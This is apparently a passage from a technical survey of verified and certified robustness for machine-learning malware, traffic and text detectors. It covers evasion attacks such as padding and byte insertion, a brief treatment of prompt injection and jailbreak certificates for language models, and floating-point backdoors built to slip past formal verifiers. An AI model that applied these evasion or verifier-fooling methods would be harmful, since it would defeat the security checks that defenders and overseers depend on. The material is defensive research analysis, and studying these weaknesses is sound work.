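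They also kept only the four most common patterns of packet directions. Allowing either direction for each of ten packets requires 1,024 checks, as the section on queries explained, and this limit cut the number to 16. The four patterns cover about 60% of the malicious training flows, so an attacker may be able to leave the proved region by using a less common pattern.

Much of the work was manual. Some rules needed more than 40 counterexamples and corrections before the verifier could prove them. For example, a rule about benign traffic might not limit a flow's duration, and the verifier might then return a "benign" flow with a negative duration that the network labels malicious. A person has to recognise this counterexample as spurious and add a limit to the rule. At about 30 seconds per counterexample, 40 rounds take only 20 minutes of computing, so the expert's work takes up most of the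 time. The expert may also mistake an unusual but real flow for an impossible one and exclude it from the proof. A follow-up paper, *Generating traffic-level adversarial examples from feature-level specifications* (Flood, Casadio and colleagues, 2025), works on connecting such rules to actual traffic.

Flood reports in the thesis that the rules lowered training accuracy from above 0.99 to between 0.88 and 0.96 and made training take considerably longer. He attributes the original score to overfitting, which is plausible given how badly the ordinary network did on other data. But even 0.96 may be too low for a detector in daily use. On data split evenly between benign and malicious flows, if half of the errors are false alarms, the detector flags 4% of benign flows, or 40,000 out of every million.

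Larger networks take much longer to verify. Flood and colleagues trained seven more networks on the same rule regions and checked GoodHTTP on each. The rule held for all of them without any changes, so an expert can develop a rule on a small network and reuse it on a bigger one. These are some of the times:

| Parameters | Time to prove GoodHTTP |
|---|---|
| 43,776 | 41 seconds |
| 449,154 | 239 seconds |
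| 963,330 | 1,023 seconds |
| 1,750,274 | 5,661 seconds |
| 2,842,882 | 19,708 seconds |

The largest network has 65 times as many parameters as the smallest and took 481 times as long to verify, about five and a half hours. The researchers stopped at four hidden layers because the time grows exponentially with depth. Marabou also couldn't verify LUCID because of LUCID's architecture. Some of these limits may be specific to Marabou, since other tools in the verification competitions handle convolutional networks and much larger ones.

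### Other verified intrusion detectors

Flood and colleagues compared their method with BARS, which certifies traffic classifiers by repeatedly adding random noise to their inputs. On the rule-trained detector, BARS produced robustness regions wider than the entire range of a feature, and its certified robustness stayed constant however large a change they considered. The noise mostly pushed features below 0, and when they clipped the values back to between 0 and 1, the label didn't change. This makes sense for a flood attack, because reducing an already short TimeElapsed keeps the flow inside the malicious rule.

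The experiment shows that BARS can give meaningless results when its noise ignores the valid range of the features. The experiment covers one kind of detector, and Flood and colleagues say that BARS works as intended in more general settings. The claim in Flood's thesis that the rule-based approach "outperforms" certification techniques is too broad for this evidence, especially since BARS was designed for local robustness, not for rules.

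At least two other studies verify intrusion detectors against small perturbations. *Verifying the robustness of machine learning based intrusion detection against adversarial perturbation* (Nowroozi, Taheri and colleagues, 2024) uses interval bounds to calculate certified accuracy for perturbations from 0.0001 to 0.9. In its tests, ReLU and a close variant made shallow networks more resistant, while tanh, a smooth S-shaped function, worked better in deep ones. These results help a developer choose between networks, but if the features are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, a perturbation of 0.9 covers most possible inputs, including many that should get different labels.

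In *PROTECTION*, Ibadulla and Asad (2026) instead use an SMT solver while training a detector for internet-connected devices. The solver checks whether small changes to a training sample could bring the classifier's output probability into a wide band around the decision boundary. If so, the sample goes to another classifier, and this repeats until every training sample has a classifier that handles it robustly. This is more ambitious than measuring the robustness of a finished network, because it tries to repair the failures. The guarantee is still local to the training samples, so it doesn't ensure that the detector will recognise new kinds of attack. A new flow also has to reach a classifier that is robust for it.

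These studies bear on Flood and colleagues' claim to be the first, as far as they know, to apply deterministic neural network verification to intrusion detection. Nowroozi and colleagues used interval bounds, which are a deterministic method, in work presented in September 2024, about seven months before Flood and colleagues presented theirs. Flood and colleagues also say that no earlier work had used verification frameworks with intrusion detectors based on machine learning. Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani had already done this for tree ensembles, with a verifier that lets the developer set a separate limit on the change to each feature. In one place in the thesis, Flood writes the more cautious "among the first", but repeats the stronger claim elsewhere. The claim would be easier to defend if it were limited to proving hand-written global rules about the structure of traffic for a neural intrusion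 detector, which none of these other studies does.

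## What can be guaranteed for raw bytes, packet sequences and text?

An extra packet at the start of a flow shifts every later packet, so it changes almost every input of the ten-packet detector from the previous section. Detectors that read raw bytes have this problem on a larger scale. If an attacker inserts a 0 at the front of a file containing the bytes 10, 200, 30, 90, the file becomes 0, 10, 200, 30, 90, and the values at all four original positions change.

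A verifier that bounds each position separately needs a box that contains the file both before and after the insertion. The second position must therefore range from 10 to 200 and the third from 30 to 200. If a file's bytes are uniformly distributed and independent of their neighbours, the range at each position after the insertion has an average width of 85, a third of the full scale. A box that wide contains so many unrelated files that a useful detector is unlikely to give them all the same label.

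Edit distance describes this attack better. It is the smallest number of single-byte insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one file into another, and in the example it is 1. *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) presents a malware detector with guarantees stated in edit distance. Checking every file within 128 edits would take more than 10^308 model runs, so it uses randomised smoothing instead.

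### Voting on randomly shortened files

Randomised smoothing turns a classifier, called the base classifier, into one that decides by vote. The base classifier labels many randomly altered copies of the input, and the smoothed classifier returns the most common label. If an attacker's change can affect only a small share of the votes, it cannot overturn a large majority. This gives a probabilistic certificate, a robustness guarantee, derived from many randomised runs, that holds with a stated high probability.

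RS-Del alters files only by deleting bytes:

1. It copies the file and deletes each byte independently with probability p. With p = 99.5%, the 33,334-byte program from the first section shrinks to about 167 bytes, still in their original order.
2. The base classifier labels what is left. After 1,000 such copies, the majority decides the label.
3. Another 4,000 copies give a lower limit μ on the true share of votes for that label, with 95% confidence.
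4. A formula converts μ into a number of edits that can't change the label.

The formula is easiest to derive for replacements. Suppose the attacker replaces r bytes, and the program deletes the same positions from the original and the modified file. With probability p^r it deletes all r replaced bytes, so the two leftovers are identical and get the same vote. The attack can therefore change at most 1 − p^r of the votes:

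share of votes after the attack ≥ μ − (1 − p^r).

The label holds as long as this is above one half. With p = 99.5% and r = 137, p^r is 0.503, so a nearly unanimous vote still gives the same label after 137 replacements. For insertions and deletions, Huang and colleagues match what is left of the two files using the longest subsequence of bytes the files share. Replacements are the worst case, so the same limit covers any mix of 137 insertions, deletions and replacements.

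They applied this to MalConv, a convolutional network that reads up to 2 MB of raw bytes, and trained it on randomly shortened files. The table gives accuracy on two collections of Windows programs:

| Bytes deleted | Median certified edits | Largest possible | Accuracy, Sleipnir2 | Accuracy, VTFeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary MalConv) | – | – | 98.9% | 98.9% |
| 97% | 22 | 22 | 97.4% | 92.1% |
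| 99% | 68 | 68 | 98.1% | 86.9% |
| 99.5% | 137 | 138 | 96.5% | – |
| 99.9% | 688 | 692 | 83.7% | – |

The good results come from Sleipnir2, whose benign files all came from one Windows 7 machine with a few hundred extra packages. Huang and colleagues suggest that detection may be easy on their data, for example because byte frequencies survive deletion. Performance drops much more on VTFeed, a sample of files uploaded to VirusTotal in 2020. The paper's text gives this drop as at most 7 points, but its table shows 12 points with 99% deletion.

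The certified size depends almost entirely on p. Even if all 4,000 votes agree, the lower limit μ is about 99.9% and the formula gives a certified size of 137, which the median file already reaches. A better base classifier could therefore improve accuracy at 99.5% deletion but would hardly increase the certified size.

A defender can certify malicious files against more edits by requiring less than a majority of votes to label a file malicious. If 5% of the votes are enough, the median certificate rises to 578 edits for malicious files and falls to 10 for benign ones, which few attackers want to change. Huang and colleagues adjusted the base classifier to keep false alarms at 0.5%, and the detector still missed about 7% of malware.

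Certifying 13,904 Sleipnir2 files with 95% deletion took 65 GPU-hours, or about 17 seconds per file, while ordinary MalConv labelled all of them in five minutes. The deletion code ran unoptimised on the CPU, and speeding it up could probably save most of the certification time. In a separate timing test on a 1 MB file, generating 1,000 shortened copies took 8.8 seconds, while labelling them took 0.04 seconds because they were short.

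### How much do attackers change?

Huang and colleagues also measured how many edits published attacks make. The success rates below are for Sleipnir2 and VTFeed, in that order. The smoothed detector in this test used 97% deletion, so it could certify at most 22 edits.

| Attack | Median edits | Success against ordinary MalConv | Success against RS-Del |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing header fields | 17 bytes | 0.6%, 1.0% | 0%, 0% |
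| Changing the old DOS header | 58 bytes | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |
| Moving code to a new section | 17.2 KB | 73.8%, 94.1% | 56.7%, 74.5% |
| Filling unused space | 34.7 KB | 57.9%, 96.0% | 85.3%, 43.9% |
| Appending sections of benign files | 2.10 MB | 99.2%, 76.2% | 54.1%, 100% |

A certificate for 137 edits would typically cover the first two attacks, but these almost never worked on the undefended detector. The attacks that work change 100 to 15,000 times as many bytes. Smoothing made some of them harder and others easier.

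Huang and colleagues defend the focus on small edits with a test of YARA rules, which analysts write to recognise malware by its strings and byte patterns. In 83% of the matches they examined, fewer than 128 bytes triggered the rule, so an attacker could escape most rules with an edit of that size. This is a fair reason to care about small edits, but the test covered YARA rules rather than neural classifiers.

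Even with more deletion, random deletion can't guarantee protection against the simple padding attack from the first section, however good the base classifier is. For a nearly unanimous majority vote, the certified size r is about 0.69/(1 − p), so each copy of an n-byte file keeps about 0.69·n/r bytes on average. Certifying against an attack that doubles the file's length requires r = n, so the base classifier would have to recognise malware from less than one byte on average. Requiring only 5% of the votes instead of a majority raises that to three bytes.

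Deleting whole machine instructions instead of bytes extends the guarantee to somewhat larger changes. At 99.5% deletion, this version also certifies 137 edits, with 96.8% accuracy, but each edit can replace a whole instruction. These changes are still far smaller than those made by an attack that adds megabytes.

### Voting over windows

*DRSM* (Saha, Wang and colleagues, 2024) certifies robustness to much larger changes, provided that the attacker changes only one continuous block. It cuts the first 2 MB of a file into equal windows, runs MalConv on each and takes the majority label. It uses no randomness, so its certificates are exact. The windows together contain the same bytes as the whole input, so labelling them should take about as much computation as one ordinary MalConv run.

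Suppose 15 of 20 windows vote malicious and 5 vote benign. A replaced block no longer than a window overlaps at most two of them. If both switch from malicious to benign, the vote becomes 13 to 7, and the gap of 10 shrinks by 4. The label holds. In general, a block of length b touches at most

Δ = ⌈b/w⌉ + 1

windows of length w, and the malicious label is certain if the malicious votes exceed the benign ones by at least 2Δ (DRSM counts a tie as malicious). In the example, even a block that touches five windows can't change the label.

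| Windows | Length of each | Accuracy | Certified robust accuracy, Δ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 512 KB | 98.18% | 12.2% |
| 8 | 256 KB | 97.79% | 40.85% |
| 12 | 171 KB | 95.88% | 46.21% |
| 16 | 128 KB | 93.3% | 49.17% |
| 20 | 102 KB | 91.15% | 52.68% |
| 24 | 85 KB | 90.24% | 53.97% |

Ordinary MalConv scored 98.61% on the same files. Δ = 2 allows a block of up to 256 KB with eight windows but only 85 KB with 24, so the better results for more windows in the last column don't show that the detector is more robust. The paper's text also gives a certified accuracy of 37% to 64% for a 200 KB change. The upper end can't be right, because no model in the table reaches 54% on the test set even for the smallest change.

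Many files probably fail certification because they are too short. A malicious file needs at least four votes to have a lead of 2Δ = 4, and DRSM ignores windows that contain only filler after the end of the file. With eight windows, a file must be longer than 768 KB to get four votes. The 33,334-byte program gets one vote in every version of DRSM, so its label can never be certified.

Saha and colleagues include inserted bytes in the attacks they cover, but the argument fails for an insertion in the middle of a file. Suppose each of the 15 malicious windows votes that way because its last four bytes form a suspicious instruction. If the attacker inserts one byte near the start of the file, every later byte shifts by one, and the last byte of each instruction moves into the next window. No window then contains a complete instruction, so all 15 votes can switch after a one-byte change, although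 the formula allows for two. Appending bytes is safe because the existing windows stay where they are. Inserting a multiple of the window length at a window boundary is also safe, provided the base classifier ignores a window's position.

A second study of the same idea, *Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing* (2024), also claims certificates for both padding and injected content, arguing that the attacker influences a limited number of chunks. This is true of padding, but it is true of injection only if the later chunks stay intact.

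In Saha and colleagues' tests, appended bytes evaded ordinary MalConv in 82.5% of cases, DRSM with four windows in 10%, and DRSM with eight windows in 7%. Attacks that edit code throughout the file also mostly succeeded less often against DRSM than against ordinary MalConv. They did not test an attack designed to change every window, which they consider challenging but feasible.

### Noise for network traffic

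Smoothing also works on feature vectors. The usual version adds equally strong random noise to every feature and certifies a ball around the input. Because traffic features have different units, *BARS* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gives each feature its own amount of noise and searches for amounts that enlarge the certified region. The guarantee covers attacks that shift the features by a limited amount.

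They certified three existing systems, using 10,000 noisy copies of each flow or packet record. The table gives the certified radius averaged over features and samples, followed by the total time. Each time covers 1,000 to 8,697 samples, depending on the system.

| Method | Kitsune (benign traffic) | CADE (flooding attacks) | ACID (botnet traffic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| β-CROWN, a verifier | 0.290, 10,055 s | 0.0036, 938 s | not supported |
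| Equal noise | 0.195, 13 s | 0.0035, 5 s | 0.342, 18 s |
| BARS | 0.421, 20 s | 0.0133, 10 s | 0.511, 23 s |

The time comparison exaggerates BARS's speed advantage over the verifiers, because Wang and colleagues ran each verifier at 100 different radii. A binary search would reach the same precision in about seven runs, or roughly 700 seconds for Kitsune, which is still 35 times as long as BARS took. The verifiers couldn't handle ACID because it uses sine functions, though α,β-CROWN now supports trigonometric functions.

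The larger average radii are harder to interpret. If a BARS region allows a change of 0.1 in one feature and 0.9 in another, its average is 0.5, which is higher than that of a ball that allows 0.4 in both. But the region gives less protection against an attacker who can change only the first feature, because it allows a smaller change in that feature. The Kitsune column also has little to do with evasion, because BARS skips traffic that Kitsune has already flagged as abnormal. These certificates protect benign traffic from false alarms. As the previous section described, BARS also produced meaningless regions on a detector trained on traffic rules.

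An attacker who controls packets can lengthen them, delay them and insert dummy ones, all in the same flow. Separate certificates against each change don't guarantee robustness to the combination. If added delays can take away at most 30% of the votes and dummy packets at most another 30%, a unanimous label survives either change alone but may not survive both. In *CertTA*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2025) designed their smoothing to cover all three changes together. They tested it on six traffic models and two datasets and report much stronger guarantees than earlier methods. The combined attack is closer to what someone with access to one end of a connection can do, and the guarantee doesn't depend on the model's architecture. In *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026) treat the general problem of inputs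 with both discrete and continuous parts, and calculate the worst joint change directly.

*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (Li, 2026) also fits the noise to the attacker, adding it only to features that a remote attacker can directly modify. Li found that smoothing a language model that had not been trained on noisy inputs gave certified accuracies of only 14% to 33% in three of four tests, so the method needs fine-tuning first. The guarantee also does not cover the side effects described earlier. If a change to packet sizes alters a feature that received no noise, the modified flow lies outside the certified region.

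### How these certificates differ from proofs

Smoothing needs only the base classifier's labels, so the number of unstable ReLUs doesn't matter, and a developer can certify a model available only through an online interface. This is a large practical advantage over the verifiers described earlier, which need the weights and slow down sharply on some architectures.

The guarantee covers only the smoothed detector's vote. If a company certifies a smoothed detector but then runs the base classifier alone to save time, the certificate doesn't cover the labels its customers get. DRSM has the same restriction, even though its certificates aren't random.

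With 95% confidence, up to one file in 20 on average could receive a certificate that is too large, while a proof carries no such risk. A developer can lower this risk with little extra computation by labelling more copies. The certificate also applies to a vote over infinitely many copies, but the detector counts only 1,000. After 137 edits, the true share of malicious votes could be as low as 50.3%, in which case a vote of 1,000 copies would give the wrong answer about two times in five. RS-Del's full procedure guards against this by giving no answer when the vote is too close. The operator must then decide what to do with the file, and the guarantee no longer holds if the operator lets it through.

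### Text filters

Phishing and spam filters also face insertions and deletions, and changing one word can change what a message means. "Do not send us your password" and "Do send us your password" differ by one word, but a filter should treat them differently. A certificate covering any one-word edit would guarantee that both get the same label, so one of them would be misclassified. Huang and colleagues make this point about word substitutions in general, and note that some earlier methods allow only synonyms.

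RS-Del's formula also applies to words. With 90% deletion, it certifies at most six edited words, and the base filter has to classify a 100-word email from about ten of its words. A six-word guarantee covers a few misspellings but not an added paragraph, which a sender can easily include.

Formal verifiers for text usually work on embeddings. A model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the verifier checks a region around that list. A very small region may contain no sentence except the original, in which case a proof about it covers no attack. A larger region may include sentences with different meanings. This problem is Cordeiro and colleagues' embedding gap as it appears in text, where there is no known formula for turning points back into sentences.

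*NLP Verification* (2024), by Casadio and colleagues, builds the region from rewordings of a sentence. A program alters the sentence in ways meant to preserve its meaning, embeds every version, and draws a shape, such as a box, around the resulting points. A verifier then checks whether every point in the shape gets the same label. Suppose an embedding has two numbers, and a phishing message and its rewordings lie at (0.20, 0.60), (0.25, 0.55) and (0.30, 0.70). The box runs from 0.20 to 0.30 for the first number and from 0.55 to 0.70 for the second. The developer then generates new rewordings and measures the share that fall inside the box, which Casadio and colleagues call generalisability. If 80 of 100 do, the proof covers 80% of rewordings of that kind.

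This is an improvement on choosing a radius arbitrarily, because the developer learns how many plausible attacks the proof doesn't cover. That number depends on the program that generates the rewordings, though, and a phisher with a language model may write different ones. The number also doesn't include harmless messages in the box. If "Thank you for verifying your account" lands at (0.28, 0.60), a filter that satisfies the specification has to block it. A developer should therefore embed benign messages as well and check how many fall in regions that require the label "phishing".

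For large language models, *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) gives an idea of what smoothing can currently certify. The study first attacked existing deterministic defences with full knowledge of how they work, and most had nearly 0% robustness. It then calculated certificates for a smoothed version of GPT-4o on AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests. On average, the certificates covered changes to 2.02 units of text or an added suffix of 6.41 units. Attackers could easily add more than that, even if every unit were a whole word.

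Those certificates cover harmful requests that a user has altered. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions for an AI assistant in material it will read, such as a web page or an email. The instructions can be anywhere in a long document, and the attacker may control most of the text around them. Majority voting over windows works poorly here because 19 of 20 windows may be harmless even when the attacker makes no attempt at evasion.

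A filter could instead score a document by its most suspicious stretch of, say, 50 consecutive words, like the multiple-instance models in the section on files and accounts. No amount of text before or after a malicious stretch could then hide it. But a false alarm on any stretch would block the whole document. A 10,000-word report contains 9,951 stretches, so even a very low false-alarm rate per stretch could make the filter unusable. As with files, the attacker could still edit the malicious stretch itself.

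## Does a proof about the model hold for the deployed system?

A verifier proves a property of one mathematical function, but a deployed product assigns its final label in several steps, most of which lie outside that function. A parser reads the file or connection, a feature extractor computes numbers from it, other code scales them, and a copy of the model calculates a score in the machine's arithmetic. The product then compares the score with a threshold and combines the result with other detectors and with allow-lists (lists of files or senders it always allows). If any step differs from what the developer described to the verifier, the proof may not apply to the final label.

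### From the proof to the verdict

The difference can be small. The flow detector from earlier sections scores a flow by the kilobytes from the client (f), from the server (g) and in total (t):

s = ReLU(f − g) − 1.5·ReLU(t − 3) + 0.25

The earlier padding proof shows that the malicious flow (2, 1, 3) still scores at least 0.75 when the client adds up to one kilobyte. The proof assumes that t = f + g. Suppose the deployed extractor also counts packet headers in the total t, but not in f or g. If the flow has 15 packets with 40 bytes of headers each, t is 0.6 higher than the proof assumed. The original flow then scores 0.35 and is still detected, so testing it doesn't reveal the problem. The padded flow becomes (3, 1, 4.6), scores −0.15 and evades the detector.

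A scaling mistake has similar effects. If the network's input should be t/40 but an outdated settings file divides t by 30, a total of 4 produces the same input as 5.33 would with the correct scaling, and the padded flow scores −1.25. This mistake is easier to notice because the original flow also gets the label "benign".

The feature extractor's parser can read a file differently from the program that eventually uses it. Suppose Windows tolerates a damaged table in a program's header, but the extractor's parser fails on it and sets every import feature to 0. The program still runs, but its feature vector lies outside any region that the developer built around its real imports. A monotonic detector has the same weakness, because the attacker has lowered features that the guarantee assumes nobody can lower. Network sensors have an equivalent problem when they drop packets or reassemble them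 differently from the receiving computer.

Developers often convert a trained model to one file format for the verifier and another for the product, and either conversion can introduce errors. The simplest precaution is to verify the exact file that the product loads and, before each release, check that its cryptographic hash still matches that of the verified file. Customers of a cloud service can't do this because they never see the file. FlashProve, a prototype from Anthropic and several collaborators, addresses this problem for language models by attaching a cryptographic proof to each reply that shows which model produced it. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports an overhead of about 72 times per GPU on a model with 400 billion parameters. A malware classifier is far smaller, but nobody seems to have tried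 this on one. Such a proof also would not show that the classifier's input features were correct.

Other parts of the product can also override the model's label. If the product raises an alarm whenever any of its detectors does, a proof that the model's label stays malicious also holds for the product's verdict, but not if an allow-list or a second model can cancel the alarm. A product might also skip the model for very large files to save time, in which case an attacker can pad a file past the size limit to keep the model from being run on it. Proving that one detector labels a file benign doesn't rule out a false alarm, because another detector can still flag the file.

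### Thresholds, quantisation and retraining

Operators raise the threshold when a detector produces too many false alarms. In the padding example the lowest score is 0.75, so the proof holds for any threshold below that, but at a threshold of 1 the padded flow gets through. If the verifier's only output is "proved" for a threshold of 0, the developer can't tell how far the threshold can rise before the proof fails. Storing the lower bound on each sample's score is therefore worthwhile, because the developer can then calculate how many proofs hold at a new threshold without running the verifier again.

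Quantisation makes a network run faster by storing its weights, and often its intermediate values, with fewer bits. This changes the function the network computes. The variant detector from the section on verifiers, s′ = ReLU(f − g) − 1.5·ReLU(f − 2) + 0.6, has a lowest score of 0.1 in the ball of radius 1. If quantisation rounds every weight to the nearest quarter, only the 0.6 changes, to 0.5. The lowest score falls to 0, which the detector labels benign. Real quantisation uses finer steps but changes far more weights, so the developer should verify the quantised network itself.

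Retraining usually changes the function much more. Besides reusing the old splits, a developer can try to transfer many proofs at once by using the verifier to bound the difference between the old and new scores within the verified regions. If the scores differ by at most 0.2, every old proof with a lower bound above 0.2 still holds. This should work best for a quantised copy, which is close to the original, and less well for a model trained on new malware.

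New training data can also change what a specification means. If developers limit each change to 0.1% of a feature's range, as Robinette and colleagues did, an attacker can move a feature that runs from 3 to 567 by 0.56. If a new file extends the range to 1,000, the same 0.1% limit lets an attacker move the feature by almost 1.

Some guarantees hold up better across model updates. XGBoost's monotonic constraint applies to every newly trained model as long as the developer keeps it enabled, and it works at any threshold. It still depends on the extractor and on the judgement about which features attackers can lower.

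### Rounding and the order of operations

Most verifiers analyse an exact network, but the deployed network rounds after almost every operation, so the order in which it adds numbers can change the result. A machine that keeps three significant digits calculates 1,000 + 4 − 1,000 as 0, because it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, but it calculates 1,000 − 1,000 + 4 as 4. The same happens in standard 64-bit arithmetic with bigger numbers: 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 gives 0, and 2^53 − 2^53 + 1 gives 1. Graphics processors add many numbers in parallel, in an order that depends on the hardware, the software library and how many inputs they process together. The order can also change between runs.

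Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, therefore separate two kinds of soundness. A verifier is theoretically sound if its proofs are right about the network over exact real numbers. To be practically sound, it has to be right about every output that the deployed program might return:

for all x in D and all z in r(x, E): z ≥ 0.

D is the set of allowed inputs, E is the deployment environment (hardware, software, precision and order of operations), and r(x, E) is the set of scores the program could produce for x in E. They argue that no verifier they know of is practically sound in general.

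Many verifiers round their lower bounds down and their upper bounds up. The resulting bounds contain the exact value, but they may not contain the value the deployed program computes. Suppose a neuron adds 512 ones, then 2^24, then −2^24, in 32-bit arithmetic. Every step is exact in that order, so interval arithmetic returns 512 as both the lower and upper bound. If the deployed program starts with 2^24 and adds the ones next, each 1 is lost to rounding and the result is 0. Interval bounds are practically sound if the verifier adds in the same order as the deployed program, but that order is often unknown or variable. Sorting the numbers from largest to smallest doesn't reliably give the lowest result, and Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the worst order is NP-hard.

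They turned this into an attack. Starting from a small network that recognises handwritten digits, they added neurons that compute sums like the one above and flip the network's labels if the sum was computed with a certain precision or in a certain order. The machine's arithmetic triggers the backdoor, so even an ordinary image gets the wrong label. Accuracy was 98.11% with the backdoor inactive and 0.11% with it active. For one network, running in PyTorch on a graphics processor, the only difference between these two results was whether it received ten images at a time or one. A malware scanner with such a backdoor could pass a test that scans files in batches, then mislabel an email attachment scanned on its own.

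The researchers gave the networks to eight verifiers, one of them in three configurations. A verifier "found" the backdoor if it refused to certify any of 100 test images. The order-based backdoors, numbered by difficulty, ran in eight combinations of software, hardware and batch size:

| Backdoor | Where it was active | MIPVerify, MN-BaB, β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN | DeepPoly, RefinePoly, DeepZ, RefineZono |
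|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | at the precision the verifier did not use | missed | missed |
| Order 1 | 5 of 8 combinations | found | found |
| Order 2 | 1 of 8 | missed | found |
| Order 3 | none of 8 | missed | missed |

Szász and colleagues attribute the four successes on Order 2 to luck, such as unusually wide intervals, because nothing in those methods guarantees success. The failures on Order 3 are less alarming than the others because no tested machine activated that backdoor, but the researchers argue that a verifier should cover every order, since nobody can list all the ones a complex system might use. That requirement is reasonable for a model that customers run on their own hardware, but less so for one that a company runs on a single fixed system.

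### What this means for ordinary networks

These backdoors need enormous weights in exactly the right places, which ordinary training is very unlikely to produce, so they mainly threaten companies that deploy models from people they don't trust. In a network that nobody has tampered with, rounding still matters when the score is close to the threshold, and attackers look for inputs there. Szász and colleagues cite a 2025 demonstration that reordering the operations was enough to create adversarial inputs without a backdoor.

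A developer can often deal with it by requiring a margin. For a neuron that adds n products in 32-bit arithmetic, a standard result limits the rounding error, in any order, to about

n · 2^−24 · (the sum of the products' absolute values).

With 2,381 features and an absolute sum of 100, the formula gives an allowance of 0.014. The actual error is usually much smaller because individual errors partly cancel. Later layers can amplify the error, so the developer has to carry the allowance through the whole network. If the verifier's lower bound on the score exceeds the final allowance, the label holds for any order of addition. For the neuron containing 2^24, the allowance is more than 1,000, twice the correct output of 512, which would alert the developer to the backdoor. Finding the exact worst order may be intractable, but a safe overestimate takes very little computation. The overestimate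 assumes that the developer knows the lowest precision the product uses.

Szász and colleagues don't offer a practically sound verifier, and they expect one to need strong assumptions about the machine, ideally a fixed order of operations. They mention fixed-point arithmetic as an alternative because its rounding errors have a known limit. By contrast, a network with non-negative weights remains monotonic in floating-point arithmetic, provided that the order of operations is the same for both files, because rounding never makes the larger of two numbers the smaller.

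### Bugs in the verifier

A proof can also be wrong about the exact network, because verifiers can have bugs. Szász and colleagues repeated an older attack designed to cause numerical errors in verifiers that rely on an optimisation solver. MIPVerify, MN-BaB and RefinePoly produced wrong results under the attack, but it failed against verifiers that only propagate bounds.

Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) found worse problems in a certifier that Leino and colleagues had published, and describe them in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*. The certifier relies on a Lipschitz bound L, which limits how fast the gap between two of the network's outputs can change as the input moves. A label is robust at radius ε, measured as straight-line distance, if the winning output leads every other by more than ε·L. The certifier computes L by multiplying together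 the largest factor by which each layer can stretch a distance. ReLUs never increase distances, so they can't raise the product.

In the flow detector, the first layer stretches distances by at most √2 and the second by at most √3.25, so L is about 2.55. The sample's score of 1.25 then guarantees robustness up to a radius of 1.25/2.55 = 0.49. The true limit is 0.61, so the method underestimates it somewhat, but checking a label takes almost no computation once L is known.

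Tobler and colleagues found three ways to make this certifier wrong:

- They repeatedly halved the weights in one layer of a digit classifier and doubled those in the next, which leaves the network's behaviour essentially unchanged. The certifier computed a far too small L and reported 98.42% certified robust accuracy at ε = 1.58. The researchers then found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the test images that it had certified.
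- If all of a network's outputs were equal, the certifier called the label robust at any radius, although a tie is the least robust result possible. An attacker who knows the weights can search for such an input.
- For networks with very small weights, rounding turned L into 0.

The first two were ordinary programming errors, not faults in the theory. But the certifier also had a design flaw, because it estimated L with an approximation that can be too low.

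### Checking the verifier's answers

One remedy is to test verifiers on problems with known answers. For example, every property in one benchmark from the 2025 competition was false, so any "proved" result on it is wrong. On most benchmarks, a proof that nobody can refute might still be wrong, because the counterexample may be hard to find. Testing on known answers can reveal bugs in a verifier but can't rule out others.

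A verifier can also produce a proof that a much simpler program can check. In the padding example, the score is s = 2.25 − 0.5f, and the claim is that no flow with f ≤ 3 has a score of 0 or less. Such a score requires 0.5f ≥ 2.25, but multiplying f ≤ 3 by 0.5 gives 0.5f ≤ 1.5, a contradiction. The verifier only has to record the multiplier 0.5, and the checker repeats the arithmetic with exact fractions. For a branch-and-bound proof, the checker needs a record like this for every part, and it must confirm that the parts cover the whole region. A bug in the search can then make the verifier fail to find a proof, but can't make the checker accept a false one. However, proofs with millions of parts become very large. And if the checker uses exact arithmetic to model the classifier, the proof still doesn't account for rounding in the deployed system.

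A developer can instead verify the verifier itself. *ConstraintFlow* (Singh, Sarita and colleagues, 2024) introduces a small programming language of the same name, in which a researcher writes down how a verifier computes bounds for each kind of operation. An SMT solver then checks each rule. For a ReLU, the solver checks whether any input within the incoming bounds could produce an output outside the new ones. DeepPoly's rules take 13 lines in this language, compared with thousands of lines of C in the existing version, so a person can review them. But the check covers only the rules, so the existing C program could still contain bugs. The check also works over real numbers, so it doesn't account for floating-point rounding.

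Tobler and colleagues went further and verified the program that runs. They rewrote Leino and colleagues' certifier in Dafny, a language whose built-in verifier checks code against its specification. Their version replaces the unreliable estimate of L with a slower method that always gives a valid upper bound. It also stores numbers as exact fractions, which removes the rounding errors in the certifier. The program calculates L once and reuses it for every input, so the lost speed matters less than it would in a verifier that starts again for each sample.

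The guarantee applies only to fully connected ReLU networks, which the program models without the constant terms that most layers add. It also assumes that the network's output is exactly what real-number arithmetic would give, which is rarely true of a deployed network. Tobler and colleagues acknowledge that some floating-point issues remain. The region that the guarantee covers is a plain ball, so for malware it has all the problems that the first section described. Tobler and colleagues estimate that verifying a program takes about ten times as much effort as writing it, which helps explain why they chose a simple certifier over something like α,β-CROWN.

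### Verifying the feature extractor

The feature extractor is ordinary software, so developers could verify it with existing methods for parsers and decoders. Those methods used to take years of expert work, but Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that language models can now do much of that work. In a project with the company Theorem that did not involve classifiers, the model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

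The researchers started from fuzz tests, which feed a library large numbers of generated inputs to check for crashes. Claude turned these tests into specifications that cover all allowed inputs and wrote the proofs, which a separate program, Rocq, checked. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover inputs under 64 MB and show that the program exits normally, without a crash or memory error. One of the bugs that turned up, in an image decoder, needed about 64 MB of input and over 2 GB of memory to trigger, which helps explain why fuzzing had missed it.

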